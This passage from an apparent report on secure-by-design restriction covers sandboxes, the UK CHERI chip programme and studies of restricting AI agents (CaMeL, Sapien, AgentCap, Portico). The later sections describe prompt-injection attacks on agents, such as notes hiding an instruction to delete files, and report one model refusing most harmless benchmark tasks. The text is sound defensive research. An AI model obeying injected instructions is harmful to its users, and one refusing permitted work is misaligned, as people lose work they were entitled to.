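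Microsoft tried again in 2017 with Windows 10 S, which ran on ordinary PC processors but accepted outside programs only from Microsoft's store. This time users could switch to full Windows. Thurrott's *Windows 10 S is Dead, Long Live S Mode* reported internal Microsoft figures for other manufacturers' machines, which were mostly cheap. About 60% of users stayed with the restricted version. Of those who switched, 60% did so within 24 hours, and 83% of users who had not switched after a week never did.

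Out of 100 users, then, 24 left on the first day, and the figures imply that about 4 more left during the rest of the week and about 12 later. Many people apparently did not need outside programs or did not care enough to change the setting, while those who did need them found out almost immediately. In 2018 Microsoft turned the separate edition into an optional "S mode" for other versions of Windows. It also dropped a planned $49 charge for leaving, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft To Add Windows 10 S Mode to All Editions* (2018). S mode shows that a restrictive default can keep a majority of users even when leaving is free, at least on cheap machines.

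### How much the successful boundaries protect

All these boundaries are coarser than those in the capability designs of the 1970s. Intel's 432 was designed to limit each procedure to the objects it needed, while a phone limits each app and a cloud hypervisor limits each virtual machine. Programs inside a customer's virtual machine have as much ambient authority as on any other server. Blochberger and colleagues give the example of a malicious messaging app that is allowed to read the user's contacts and use the network, and can therefore upload the whole address book without breaking any rule.

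Permissions also tend to accumulate. Mac developers give a sandboxed app access to a resource by adding an "entitlement", and Blochberger and colleagues found that updates added more than twice as many entitlements as they removed. The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026) says that each outside resource an app can reach makes its sandbox less effective, though it considers a balanced compromise possible. This supports the prediction that owners loosen fixed limits on general-purpose products.

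However, part of the older idea has reached ordinary users. When someone opens a file in a sandboxed Mac app, a system called Powerbox displays the file dialog outside the app, and the app gets access to the file the user selects. Users grant this access by doing something they would have done anyway. This is very close to the capability version of Word. In the 2018 sample, 45% of sandboxed apps could both read and change files chosen this way, compared with 54% in the later study.

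Even coarse restrictions improve security. An app that cannot read another app's private files is a real improvement on a PC program that can read everything its user owns. Phones, browsers and clouds count as wins for restriction under the definition of secure by design used here, but the boundaries they enforce are between large units. Their success is therefore little evidence of whether developers would accept least privilege for every component.

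### Security and commercial control

A company that can make developers accept a sandbox can also charge them and keep out competitors. Apple took a 30% commission on most app sales, and the judge in the Epic case found that neither competition nor the cost of running the store had determined the rate. Apple also makes exceptions for itself. In the Mac sample, only its own apps used "private entitlements", permissions that outside developers may not use.

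A sandbox and an exclusive store are separate restrictions, though. The sandbox limits what an app can do, and the store limits which apps people can install. The judge found that controlling distribution improved security, mainly because human reviewers could catch apps that tricked people. But Apple could review an app and then let the developer distribute it elsewhere. When Apple developed iOS, it considered approving software with a digital signature, which could have let developers distribute it themselves. The digital-rights group EFF (2022) argued on appeal that this model would offer comparable security, and that Apple's rules prevented the market from serving customers with different security needs.

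Mass-market sandboxing does not depend on an exclusive store. Android users can install apps from outside Google Play, and the kernel confines those apps too. Since March 2024, Apple has had to allow other app stores on iPhones in the European Union, and apps from those stores still run in the iPhone's sandbox. Store revenue may have encouraged Apple to keep tight control, but it was not necessary for the sandbox to succeed. On the Mac, by contrast, the App Store's sandbox requirement mattered a great deal because the operating system did not require the App Sandbox for other software.

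### Conditions for success

| System | Existing software | Way around the restriction | Other attraction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone and Android sandboxes | None to preserve | None for ordinary apps | A new kind of computer | Won |
| Browser sandboxes | Ran almost unchanged | Rarely used | One page can crash without closing the rest | Won |
| Cloud virtual machines | Ran almost unchanged | Rent or buy a whole computer | Cheaper, shared hardware | Won |
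| Memory Integrity Enforcement | Ran unchanged | Outside developers need not use it | The rest of the phone | Standard on new iPhones |
| Mac App Sandbox | Often needed changes | Sell outside the store | The store's customers | Nearly universal in the store, uncommon elsewhere |
| Windows RT | Did not run | Buy an ordinary PC | Battery life | Abandoned |
| Windows 10 S | Ran only if in the store | Switch to full Windows | Speed | About 40% of users left |

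How a system treated existing software best distinguishes the clear winners from the Windows failures. Phones had no existing software to preserve, and browsers and clouds isolated old software without requiring anyone to rewrite it. Windows RT had existing software to preserve but offered no such way to keep running it. The owner's power to impose the restriction on everyone also seems important, since most Mac developers left the sandbox off when they could. But Microsoft had that power over Windows RT, which still failed, so it is not enough alone.

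Other conditions help but are not essential. It helps if users hardly notice the restrictions, as with browsers and cloud services, but phone users answer permission questions and still buy phones. It also helps if the vendor bears heavy losses when its boundaries fail, as cloud companies do, but Apple and Google mainly risk their reputations when a malicious app steals someone's data. Every winner offered something customers wanted besides security. Windows RT did too, but its longer battery life did not make up for the missing programs.

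It is easy to draw up a list that fits so few cases, so this one should be checked against the earlier histories. IBM's AS/400 fits well, because one company controlled the hardware and operating system, customers' programs survived hardware changes, and most customers had other reasons to buy it. Java's Security Manager was optional and made work for developers. The VAX kernel could run existing operating systems, but it was slow and offered little except security. Deno eventually ran much of the existing Node software, but nobody had to use it. Compatibility removed one objection to the VAX kernel and Deno, but it did not give most customers a reason to choose them.

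## The British programme to bring CHERI chips to market

CHERI revives capability hardware as an extension to ordinary processors, so customers can keep most of their existing software. Cambridge University and SRI International, an American research institute, have been developing it since 2010. In 2019 the British government committed £70 million to Digital Security by Design, a programme to get companies to build and sell computers that used CHERI. The programme ended in 2025 with a fast prototype chip and a large stock of software adapted for CHERI, but no product on the market.

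### Pointers that carry their own limits

Programs written in C and C++, which include most operating systems and browsers, find their data through pointers. On an ordinary computer, a pointer is just a memory address. Suppose a program sets aside 100 bytes for a customer's name and an attacker submits a 200-byte name. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the result is a buffer overflow, which may let the attacker take over the program.

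A CHERI processor replaces the address with a 128-bit capability. As Edge explains, the capability contains the address, the limits of the memory the program may use, and permissions to read, write or execute that memory. In the example, the limits cover 100 bytes, so the processor stops the program when it tries to write the 101st. The compiler sets most of these limits, so programmers seldom have to.

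As on IBM's System/38, each capability has a hidden tag, which the processor clears if a program overwrites any part of the capability with ordinary data. A program can make a new capability only from one it already has, and the new one cannot allow more than the original. When the machine starts, the system software has a capability covering all of memory and hands out narrower ones derived from it.

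CHERI stores the limits in the pointer itself, so the processor does not have to look them up in a list as in Dennis and Van Horn's scheme. This makes pointers twice the size of ordinary ones. They were four times the size until CHERI's designers found a way to compress the limits.

CHERI needs help from software to stop use-after-free errors, because a capability to memory remains valid after that memory is released. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) describes the hardware as providing only the building blocks for this protection. The system must not reuse released memory until it has revoked every old capability to that memory.

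The same hardware can divide one program into compartments. For example, a photo editor could give an image-processing library access to the picture and some working memory, but not to passwords stored elsewhere in the program. Phone sandboxes don't separate an app from its libraries this way. Compartments are less developed than CHERI's memory protection, though, and in 2025 the developers adapting Linux to CHERI were only starting to work on them.

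### How much software has to change

In 2021 Capabilities Limited, which grew out of the Cambridge laboratory, spent three staff-months adapting part of an open-source desktop system to CHERI. *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, a summary on Light Blue Touchpaper by one of the company's leaders, reports that the team changed about 1,600 of 6 million lines of code, or 0.026%. The team also reviewed five years of security advisories for some of this software and judged that CHERI would have substantially mitigated 73.8% of them.

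The team worked on only part of a much larger system and had limited ways to check that the adapted software worked. It ran the software on an emulator, so it could not measure speed. The 73.8% also includes the expected benefits of compartments, which the team had designed only on a whiteboard. The team members were CHERI's own developers, who knew better than most people which lines to change.

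Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich later tried the same thing without that advantage. In *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026), they describe adapting six database systems. Where they succeeded, they too changed very little code. SQLite, which has about 404,000 lines, needed 35 new ones. But they could not adapt MySQL, because it depends on an encryption library that nobody had converted to full CHERI protection. DuckDB worked only for simple queries, even after considerable effort.

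The share of lines changed is a poor measure of how much work porting takes, because a program with full CHERI protection needs a CHERI version of every library it uses, and one missing library can block the whole project. Java developers had a similar problem when they tried to use the Security Manager with libraries whose authors had not prepared for it.

### How much speed CHERI costs

Most measurements come from Morello, the programme's prototype, which Arm made by adding CHERI to an existing server processor. *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* (Watson, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) compares seven programs from a standard test suite with and without CHERI's protection. On the design Arm manufactured, full protection made the programs 30% slower on average.

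Arm had only a year to design Morello, so its engineers left parts of the original processor unchanged, which caused delays when programs ran. Fast processors predict which instructions will come next so they can start on them early. Morello could not predict the new memory limits when a program jumped from one library to another, so it often had to wait. It also paused when storing capabilities. Watson and colleagues estimated how much time a better design would save.

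| What Watson and colleagues ran | Average slowdown | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection on Morello's original design | 30.48% | Arm designed the chip in a year |
| The same design, with looser limits on jumps | 15.17% | This weakens the protection |
| The looser limits, plus a fix for the pauses | 7.72% | Arm has not manufactured this design |
| The looser limits and the fix, plus more room for waiting writes | 6.28% | Arm has not manufactured this design |
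| Ordinary code with pointers twice as large | 2.2–3.2% | The code makes no use of capabilities |

The last row is their estimate for a future optimised chip. It assumes that larger pointers are the main unavoidable overhead and good engineering can remove nearly all the rest. Watson and colleagues, who work at Cambridge, Arm and Google, warn that results from Morello do not reliably predict the speed of a commercial chip. They tested only programs that ran without changes, used a smaller workload than the suite's full one, and left protection for released memory turned off. Their 2–3% estimate is informed, but they helped to create the technology.

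Tests on the chip Arm built gave less encouraging and very uneven results. *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter* (2023) reports that Python programs took 1.4 to 2 times as long, even after the researchers tuned the software. In tests in Munich, the database LevelDB slowed by an average of 53% and Redis by 5%, while SQLite showed no clear difference. Programs that follow or change many pointers slowed the most. CHERI also increased memory use by up to 66%.

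Most buyers might not notice if CHERI slowed a chip by 3%, but they would notice a 30% slowdown. The processor designer Codasip can compare its CHERI model, the X730, with an otherwise similar model without CHERI. According to Edge, the company reports a slowdown and an increase in chip area of less than 5% each. Codasip wants to sell the design, so independent tests would be more convincing. In November 2026, Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues still described CHERI's effect on performance as "understudied" in *TechReport*, and released a simulator to help researchers investigate it.

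CHERI also competes with memory tagging, which is easier to adopt and which Apple uses in a modified form on the iPhone. Meignan--Masson and colleagues tested Arm's version on a different device and found a typical slowdown of about 10% or less. All six databases they tested, including MySQL, ran with it. In their tests, tagging caught 89% of attempts to reach memory outside the permitted area, while CHERI caught them all. A phone maker can therefore get much of CHERI's benefit without asking developers to release new versions of their programs.

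### Paying to break a deadlock

The case for Digital Security by Design rested on a declared market failure. The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), written by the consultancy RSM for UKRI, the public agency that ran the programme, describes a deadlock in which chip makers would not build hardware that had no software, and developers would not write software for hardware that did not exist. Customers were not asking for either because most were unaware of the risks.

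The government paid for both hardware and software. Arm received £37.5 million to develop Morello with Cambridge and Edinburgh universities. Other grants paid for academic research, software, trials in industries such as car-making and online retail, and a centre to study why companies adopt secure technology. Researchers had previously tested CHERI on reprogrammable chips that ran at about 100 MHz or less, while Morello ran at 2.5 GHz and could handle a full desktop. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025) notes that Arm made only a limited number of Morello boards, but Watson and colleagues estimate that more than 70 organisations used the platform to adapt over 100 million lines of open-source code.

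This removed part of the deadlock. But the official diagnosis covered coordination and lack of information, and included little about externalities. The programme did not make vendors or buyers pay for the harm that insecure products cause other people. If real buyers bear as little of the loss as the buyer in the earlier worked example, paying for hardware and software would not have been enough.

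### What the evaluators found

RSM's evaluators set out the steps by which the programme should lead to sales, then used project documents, monitoring data and interviews to check which steps had happened. They had agreed with UKRI at the start that they could not find a suitable comparison group, because there were few projects and rejected applicants were unlikely to do similar work without funding. Of the 25 people they interviewed for the final report, 21 had received awards from the programme and only two were outside experts.

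Private companies had contributed more than £238 million, twice the target of £117 million. About £102 million came mainly from Arm for work on Morello, and another £132 million was related spending by 13 sources, including Microsoft and Google. Large companies evidently thought CHERI was worth investigating, but this was research spending, and they had not committed to putting it in products. The evaluators expected another £190 million in the next few years, which would bring the total to only about £429 million, against a target of £800 million by 2027.

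The programme delivered its prototype and exceeded its targets for jobs and postgraduate degrees. The evaluators judged it a success against its original objectives for activities and outputs. They found no live products, so they could not measure any reduction in cyber attacks.

The original plan was for Arm to put CHERI into a reference design, a blueprint that other companies use to make chips. The maker of a major operating system such as Android, iOS or Windows would then adopt it. The evaluators concluded this was unlikely in the medium term. The technology worked, but they called updating existing software "prohibitive" and thought companies would not do it without demand from a major supplier of mobile devices or software. CHERI would also compete for space on the chip with features customers wanted more.

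That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the same report's claim that projects had needed to change less than 0.1% of their code, but both could be true. In a collection of 100 million lines, 0.1% is 100,000 lines, and somebody has to find them, test the results and maintain the new versions. App developers would have to do some of this work for phones that did not yet exist. The word "prohibitive" refers to the cost of getting a whole industry to move, and editing the code is only part of that.

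### Two other surveys of the market

The evaluators reached much the same view of phones as *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study done a year earlier for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and based on interviews, a survey and business data. Its researchers thought phone makers were unlikely to adopt CHERI soon, and that makers of small connected devices were the most likely first customers. Telecoms and car companies might follow, but they replace their technology slowly. The researchers thought many of the significant barriers were economic. The senior managers who would have to approve the spending also knew less about CHERI than their engineers did. RSM's evaluators drew on this study, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

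The CHERI Alliance, a trade association that promotes the technology, reported in its *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) that adoption was growing but still mostly at the stage of evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. Software was progressing faster than hardware. The barriers included a shortage of production chips, incomplete standards, too few trained people and "limited commercial demand". The Alliance has an interest in presenting CHERI as close to success, so its admission of weak demand is more persuasive than its optimism about growth.

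### Chips since the evaluation

Codasip announced a commercial CHERI processor in October 2023, but the evaluators found that customers still could not buy it in July 2025. SCI Semiconductor, founded in 2023 to bring a small version of CHERI to market, appears to be the closest to selling a finished chip. Its chip, ICENI, is a microcontroller, a simple processor that runs a single device such as an industrial sensor.

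SCI's schedule has slipped. lowRISC, which designs open-source chips and worked with SCI, had announced that ICENI would be available in the second half of 2025. That November, CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025) reported that the first chips were on their way back from the factory and that mass production would begin in 2026. The following March, CHERIoT Platform's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), by a co-founder of SCI, announced that the chips had arrived and were working.

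SCI raised £5 million in September 2026 to increase production and had more than £2 million in orders, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026). The orders are the clearest sign so far that someone will pay for CHERI, although £2 million is very small for the chip business. It is unclear whether ICENI has gone on general sale, because two months later Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as "developing" its microcontrollers and processors.

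### What interviews can show about causes

People who worked on a project can reliably report what they built, what delayed them and what their customers asked for, but they are less able to judge whether the work would have happened without public money. Microsoft, for instance, began adapting CHERI to microcontrollers without direct funding from the programme. It was already involved in the programme by then, so nobody can say how much credit the government deserves.

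Award recipients may also hope for more funding. In the final interviews, they and the other interviewees mentioned government regulation, standards and policy more often than any other outside influence on security projects. They may be right, and the Orange Book is a useful precedent, since vendors produced C2 systems once agencies had to use them. But companies that hope to sell CHERI products would benefit from such a rule whether or not it was good policy. The evaluation includes little from firms that looked at CHERI and turned it down, whose reasons would better explain why it has not sold.

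Interviews also cannot separate causes that reinforce each other, such as weak demand and a shortage of chips, because an interviewee may name either one as the main barrier. Sales figures would help more. If the deadlock was the real obstacle, sales should grow quickly once chips and software are both available at a reasonable price. If sales stay low, buyers probably do not value the protection enough to pay for it, or prefer a cheaper alternative such as tagging.

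### Are microcontrollers a retreat?

The original plan did not include microcontrollers. Microsoft published CHERIoT, its version of CHERI for these small chips, in September 2022. The programme then paid for CHERIoT test boards and used them for its last group of companies. This was a retreat from the original aim of reaching phones and their enormous stock of software.

Small processors were also a sensible place to start. The DSIT researchers point out that they are simpler and cheaper to design, and that many products that use them have little old software to preserve. A new device can have software written for CHERI from the beginning. Some industrial equipment stays in use for many years, so its owner could save money if it needed fewer security patches. A factory's operator would also bear much of the loss if an attacker stopped its machines. These conditions resemble those in which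 Plessey sold its capability computer for telephone exchanges and army communications, and they fit the theory's prediction that buyers will pay to protect their own property.

Success with microcontrollers would help larger CHERI chips by giving engineers experience, improving compilers, and providing chip makers with evidence that customers will pay. RISC-V International, which manages an open processor standard that competes with Arm's designs, is working on a common CHERI base that CHERIoT's developers hope to share with other designs. Work on larger systems also continues at Codasip, which is adapting Linux to CHERI.

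But software for a factory sensor is of little use on a phone. Even if millions of CHERI microcontrollers were sold, most of the porting work that blocked Arm's route would remain, and memory tagging gives phone makers less reason to do it. CHERI could therefore do well in small devices and never reach the computers the government had in mind in 2019.

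## Tests of what restriction costs an AI agent

CHERI slows programs and uses extra memory. With an AI agent, the bigger worry is that a restriction will stop it from finishing its work. Researchers test for this by giving an agent the same tasks with and without a restriction and counting how many it completes. If the agent completes far fewer tasks when restricted, companies would have a strong reason to drop the restriction, much as most Java developers left the Security Manager off.

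### Why an agent's authority is hard to specify

The earlier GitLab example showed that an agent's permissions have to come from the user's request instead of a developer's list. The request is in ordinary language and often vague. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of an agent that needs a money-sending tool to refund someone who paid the user last week. Using the same tool while summarising the user's inbox would be theft. A fixed rule has to allow the tool for both tasks or for neither. Even a rule written just for the refund cannot name the recipient or the amount, because the agent has to look them up first.

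The authority an agent needs also changes from one request to the next. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent that connects to GitHub with a common type of access token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough, but the user might next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and then to work in a different repository.

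Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a follow-up request arrives after the agent has read text from strangers, the safe course is to clear the agent's working memory and decide its permissions again, but the agent then loses what it has learned.

A list of permitted tools is not enough even when the task stays the same. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the results in a named GitHub repository. The PDFs should supply the numbers but should never determine which repository the agent writes to. Even without an attack, the agent could mistake a table heading for the repository's name. In an ordinary program, the programmer decides which input goes where, but in an agent any input can influence any choice.

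Agents that operate a web browser are even harder to restrict because they work through clicks and keystrokes. The same click can open a page or delete an account, so a rule about clicks is of little use. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites. Those messages are easier to interpret, but the system relies on information from the websites' developers, who would have to do extra work to benefit someone else's agent.

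### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, makes the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything a stranger could have written. One language model plans the work but never sees such text, and a second reads it but cannot use tools. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", had proposed this division in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he contrasted the new design with the "alarmingly little progress" of the previous two and a half years.

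Suppose a user asks the agent to email a budget document to the address in Monday's meeting notes.

1. The planning model receives the request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program fetches the notes, has the second model find an address in them, fetches the budget and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
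3. The second model reads the notes and returns an address. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, this model has no tool for doing so, and the program has no step that deletes anything.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before it sends the email, it checks these records against a security policy. The policy might require, for instance, that the recipient already has permission to read the budget. If the check fails, the interpreter can block the email or ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot explains.

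The last step matters because the notes cannot add a step to the program but can still affect which address the second model returns. The CaMeL paper calls the labels on each piece of data "capabilities". These labels limit where data can go, so they are not capabilities in the sense used elsewhere in this report.

In the capability version of Word, the user's click identified exactly one document, but here the user has said only where to look for the address. A policy that rejects every address from the notes would block the user's request, while one that accepts any address there would offer no protection if someone had tampered with the notes. Asking the user solves the problem but adds another interruption.

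### What CaMeL costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in teams of agents, where one agent hands out work to several specialists. They used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, such as working out which of a cooling unit's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. They removed 29 tasks that no agent could have completed as written and ran the other 112 with five models. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points, so the other three lost about 27 on average.

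The researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies, so the final check in the email example did not cause any of these losses. Stricter settings could increase the losses. Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any results. If Monday's notes said the address was in an attachment, an ordinary agent would open the attachment. A CaMeL agent could do so only if the planning model had already included that step in the program.

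The planning model also needs a description of what each tool's output will look like. The existing tool descriptions did not include this, so the researchers had to add it to every tool. This is a small amount of porting work that has to be done once for each set of tools.

In return, CaMeL cut the average share of attacks that succeeded in a second benchmark from 12.9% to 0.2% across the five models. The researchers also built a version for teams of agents, which stopped every attack but completed another 3.2 percentage points fewer of the maintenance tasks. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, had helped to design CaMeL, so they had little reason to exaggerate its drawbacks. However, CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and it might reduce task completion more or less for an agent working alone than for a team.

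CaMeL is also significantly slower than simpler defences that filter the text an agent reads, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which reran it on another benchmark. For a single task, the planning model may have to write a program, rewrite it after errors, and wait for the second model to read each untrusted document.

### Authority for one task or one step

CaMeL turns the plan into a program that the agent must follow. Three systems from 2026 instead let the agent choose its own steps, and they check each action it takes. All three have useful controls, because their designers ran the same tasks without the restriction or with a different one.

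Sapien, from Google, has a language model write rules for each task before the agent starts. This model sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text from strangers cannot influence it. For the refund, the rules might require the agent to read the list of transactions, then allow a payment only to someone in last week's entries and only for the amount shown there. If the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the first rules allow it only to fetch the list. The model then writes more rules for the items on the list. When the rules block an action, the agent gets an explanation and can try something else without involving the user.

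*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) came closer to the capability systems of the 1970s. Its software issues a capability for each action, a signed token that the agent cannot forge. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must check the balance first, and the recipient's name must come from the user's request or another source that the rules mark as trusted.

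Portico, a system for coding agents, also withdraws permissions. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes an agent that has to add a timeout setting to one file and then carry the change over to a second. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, Portico grants access because the task's written contract lists that file as one the agent may need. Portico withdraws the permission once the tests pass. On an ordinary system, the agent would keep access to both files until the task ended.

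The first two systems were tested on AgentDojo, which has 97 short tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel settings, and 949 pairings of a task with an attack. Tiffany and colleagues also used Toolathlon, which has more than 600 tools and 108 tasks that can take dozens of steps. Santos-Grueiro wrote a set of coding tasks.

| System | Benchmark and models | Tasks completed | Effect on attacks or forbidden actions | Other costs |
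|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien | AgentDojo; four models | 1 to 5 fewer out of 97 | Rules excluded 93–95% of attacks | 66–144 seconds a task, against 12–62 |
| Sapien | Toolathlon; Gemini 3.8 Flash | Within 4% of the unrestricted agent | Rules excluded 65% of attacks | 679 seconds a task, against 548 |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo; GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 | 3.1 and 7.2 points fewer | Successful attacks fell from 46% to 5%, and from 33% to none | Rules written by hand; under 0.2 milliseconds a check |
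| Portico | Its author's coding tasks; Qwen3-Coder 30B | 161 of 185 runs, against 180 with a fixed list of permissions | No forbidden actions in 85 runs of a separate safety test, against 85 with full access | A written contract for each task |

The security figures measure different things. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao counted the attacks that succeeded against a working agent, which can resist some of them on its own. Tiffany and colleagues assumed an attacker already had full control of the agent, and asked whether the rules would still let it do the harm. Sapien's 65% is therefore a worst-case result, and an agent in normal use should do better.

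Comparing Sapien with a simpler restriction is more informative. For each task, a model wrote a plain list of permitted tools, with no limits on how the agent could use them. On Toolathlon, this list excluded only 32% of attacks, and agents completed fewer tasks with it than with Sapien. The plain list had to allow email to anyone or forbid it altogether, so the model often left email off, whereas Sapien could allow a message to one person. The more precise limits were safer and hindered agents less, which fits the prediction from economic theory that permissions granted for each task will do better than limits fixed in advance.

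Portico's results are similar. When Santos-Grueiro gave the agent a narrow set of permissions and no way to ask for more, it completed only 21% of the coding tasks. It completed 87% when it could ask for more, and 97% when it had a broad, fixed list of permissions.

Withdrawing permissions had a less consistent effect on task completion. Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In one test, both completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, Portico blocked every attempt and the other version allowed every one. In another 42 runs on real software projects, however, Portico completed 31 and the other version completed all 42. Some contracts had ended a permission too soon or provided no way to renew it, and sometimes the agent did not ask again.

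Much simpler measures may provide most of the protection. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested credentials that worked only for the resources a task needed. Five models each went through 1,280 runs with an attack and chose an action outside the task's limits between 113 and 636 times, depending on the model. None of the harmful actions went through. Adding a safeguard that tied the credential to its holder, or one that consulted a separate set of rules, made no measurable difference. The tasks were artificial and the limits fixed, but the result resembles the success of phone sandboxes, which are also simple and coarse.

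### Is the cost falling?

Checking permissions already adds only a trivial delay. Protection slowed Intel's 432 noticeably, but an agent waits seconds for a language model to choose each action, and a permission check takes a fraction of a millisecond. Almost all of Sapien's delay comes from writing the rules, which takes an average of 148 seconds on a Toolathlon task. This more than doubles the time for many short tasks but adds only about 24% to the long ones. The rules also seem to help agents work out what to do. On long tasks that agents completed both with and without Sapien, they took about 20% fewer steps with it.

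Losses in completed tasks also seem to be shrinking, but the evidence is mixed. CaMeL hindered the strongest models about half as much as the others. Rules written by language models seem to have improved too. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used GPT-4o to test Progent, a 2025 system in which a model writes the rules. It completed 68% of AgentDojo's tasks, while the unrestricted agent completed about 81%, a loss of roughly 13 points. Sapien lost no more than about 5 points on the same benchmark with 2026 models. The two systems also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models.

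AgentCap's results do not fit this trend. With AgentCap, GPT-5.4 lost more than twice as many points as the older GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but only about half as many on another benchmark, InjecAgent. The AgentDojo difference is four tasks out of 97, and the researchers ran each test once, so it could easily be due to chance.

The visible benefit of restriction is shrinking as well. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 36% of attempts, against Fable 5 in 1.5%, and against GPT-5.5 in none. In these tests, then, the restrictions made GPT-5.5 somewhat less useful and prevented no attacks. That comparison is misleading because, as Peters-Gill and colleagues warn, stronger attacks might still work. They cite a large public competition in which every leading model was successfully attacked. But buyers are most likely to rely on this comparison, and they already find it hard to judge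 security.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Most AgentDojo tasks take no more than five steps, but companies want agents that can work for hours. Over a longer task, an agent is more likely to run into a rule that nobody thought through, so its usefulness depends on what it does after being blocked. *APPA* (2026) tested an agent on long office tasks and found that it completed only 35% of them without its plans for recovering after a block. No attacks succeeded in those runs, so a test of security alone would not have revealed the loss of usefulness. Recovery can be difficult even on short tasks. In Sapien's AgentDojo runs, the agent followed a blocked action with a permitted one only 31% of the time, often because the task offered no other way to make the payment or send the message.

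Benchmarks also contain only tasks that someone has already thought of, so they cannot measure how restriction affects a platform's generality. When researchers tested Sapien on Toolathlon, they denied both the restricted and the unrestricted agents a tool that runs any Python code. Their reason was sound, because a rule can check the recipient of a payment but cannot easily determine what an arbitrary program will do. But such a tool lets an agent do things its designers never planned. The tests therefore provide the least evidence about the uses that restriction is likely to hinder most.

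Someone also has to write the rules, which is the kind of work Java developers refused to do for the Security Manager. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's rules after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, but a company could not do this for requests its staff have yet to make. Even so, using their own checking software, they found that two rules conflicted in a policy with only eight permissions, making it impossible to delete a customer's record. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long Portico's contracts took to write or whether two people would write the same one.

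Sapien has a language model write the rules, which saves people the labour, but the model still makes mistakes. In one case, its rules required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", and the task failed because the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". A vague request, such as "handle my inbox", produces rules so broad that they could permit real harm. Still, if models keep getting better at writing these rules, they could remove one of the main reasons that earlier systems of fine-grained permissions went unused.

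The people who designed these systems also ran most of the tests, often on tasks they had written. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) reports that an agent running on Zhang's own system passed all 33 tasks in one evaluation, with no unauthorised actions and no wrongful refusals. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) hid risky tools from an agent until it was authorised to use them, which eliminated the targeted attacks on their own benchmark. Zheng and colleagues checked their rules against recorded actions from earlier benchmarks and left tests against live attacks for later. These results show that a design can work as intended, but they are weak evidence of how often it would interfere with other people's work.

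Tests by rivals are a partial remedy, although a rival may not set up a system as carefully as its designers would. The models can also distort the results. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' adaptation of AgentDojo for teams, perhaps because it associated the simulated setting with attacks. An agent that responds to a benchmark as if it were an attack may behave quite differently in an office, so neither its task completion nor its resistance to attack on the benchmark would reliably predict its performance there.

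## How people and firms restrict agents in practice

A restriction that barely reduces an agent's performance on a benchmark can still annoy users, who may then turn it off. Most of the evidence about how people respond comes from companies that sell agents, which can observe real sessions but choose which figures to publish. Most of it also concerns coding agents, which often run on a programmer's own computer with that programmer's authority.

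### Asking before each action

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Most users were programmers, so the company expected them to understand what they were approving. Within weeks, users developed approval fatigue, paying less attention to requests as they answered more of them. By May 2026, Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

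Most commands an agent proposes are harmless, so these percentages don't prove that users were careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that even an automatic reviewer at OpenAI, built to stop dangerous actions, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

An experiment that Anthropic describes is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had answered 50 or more prompts.

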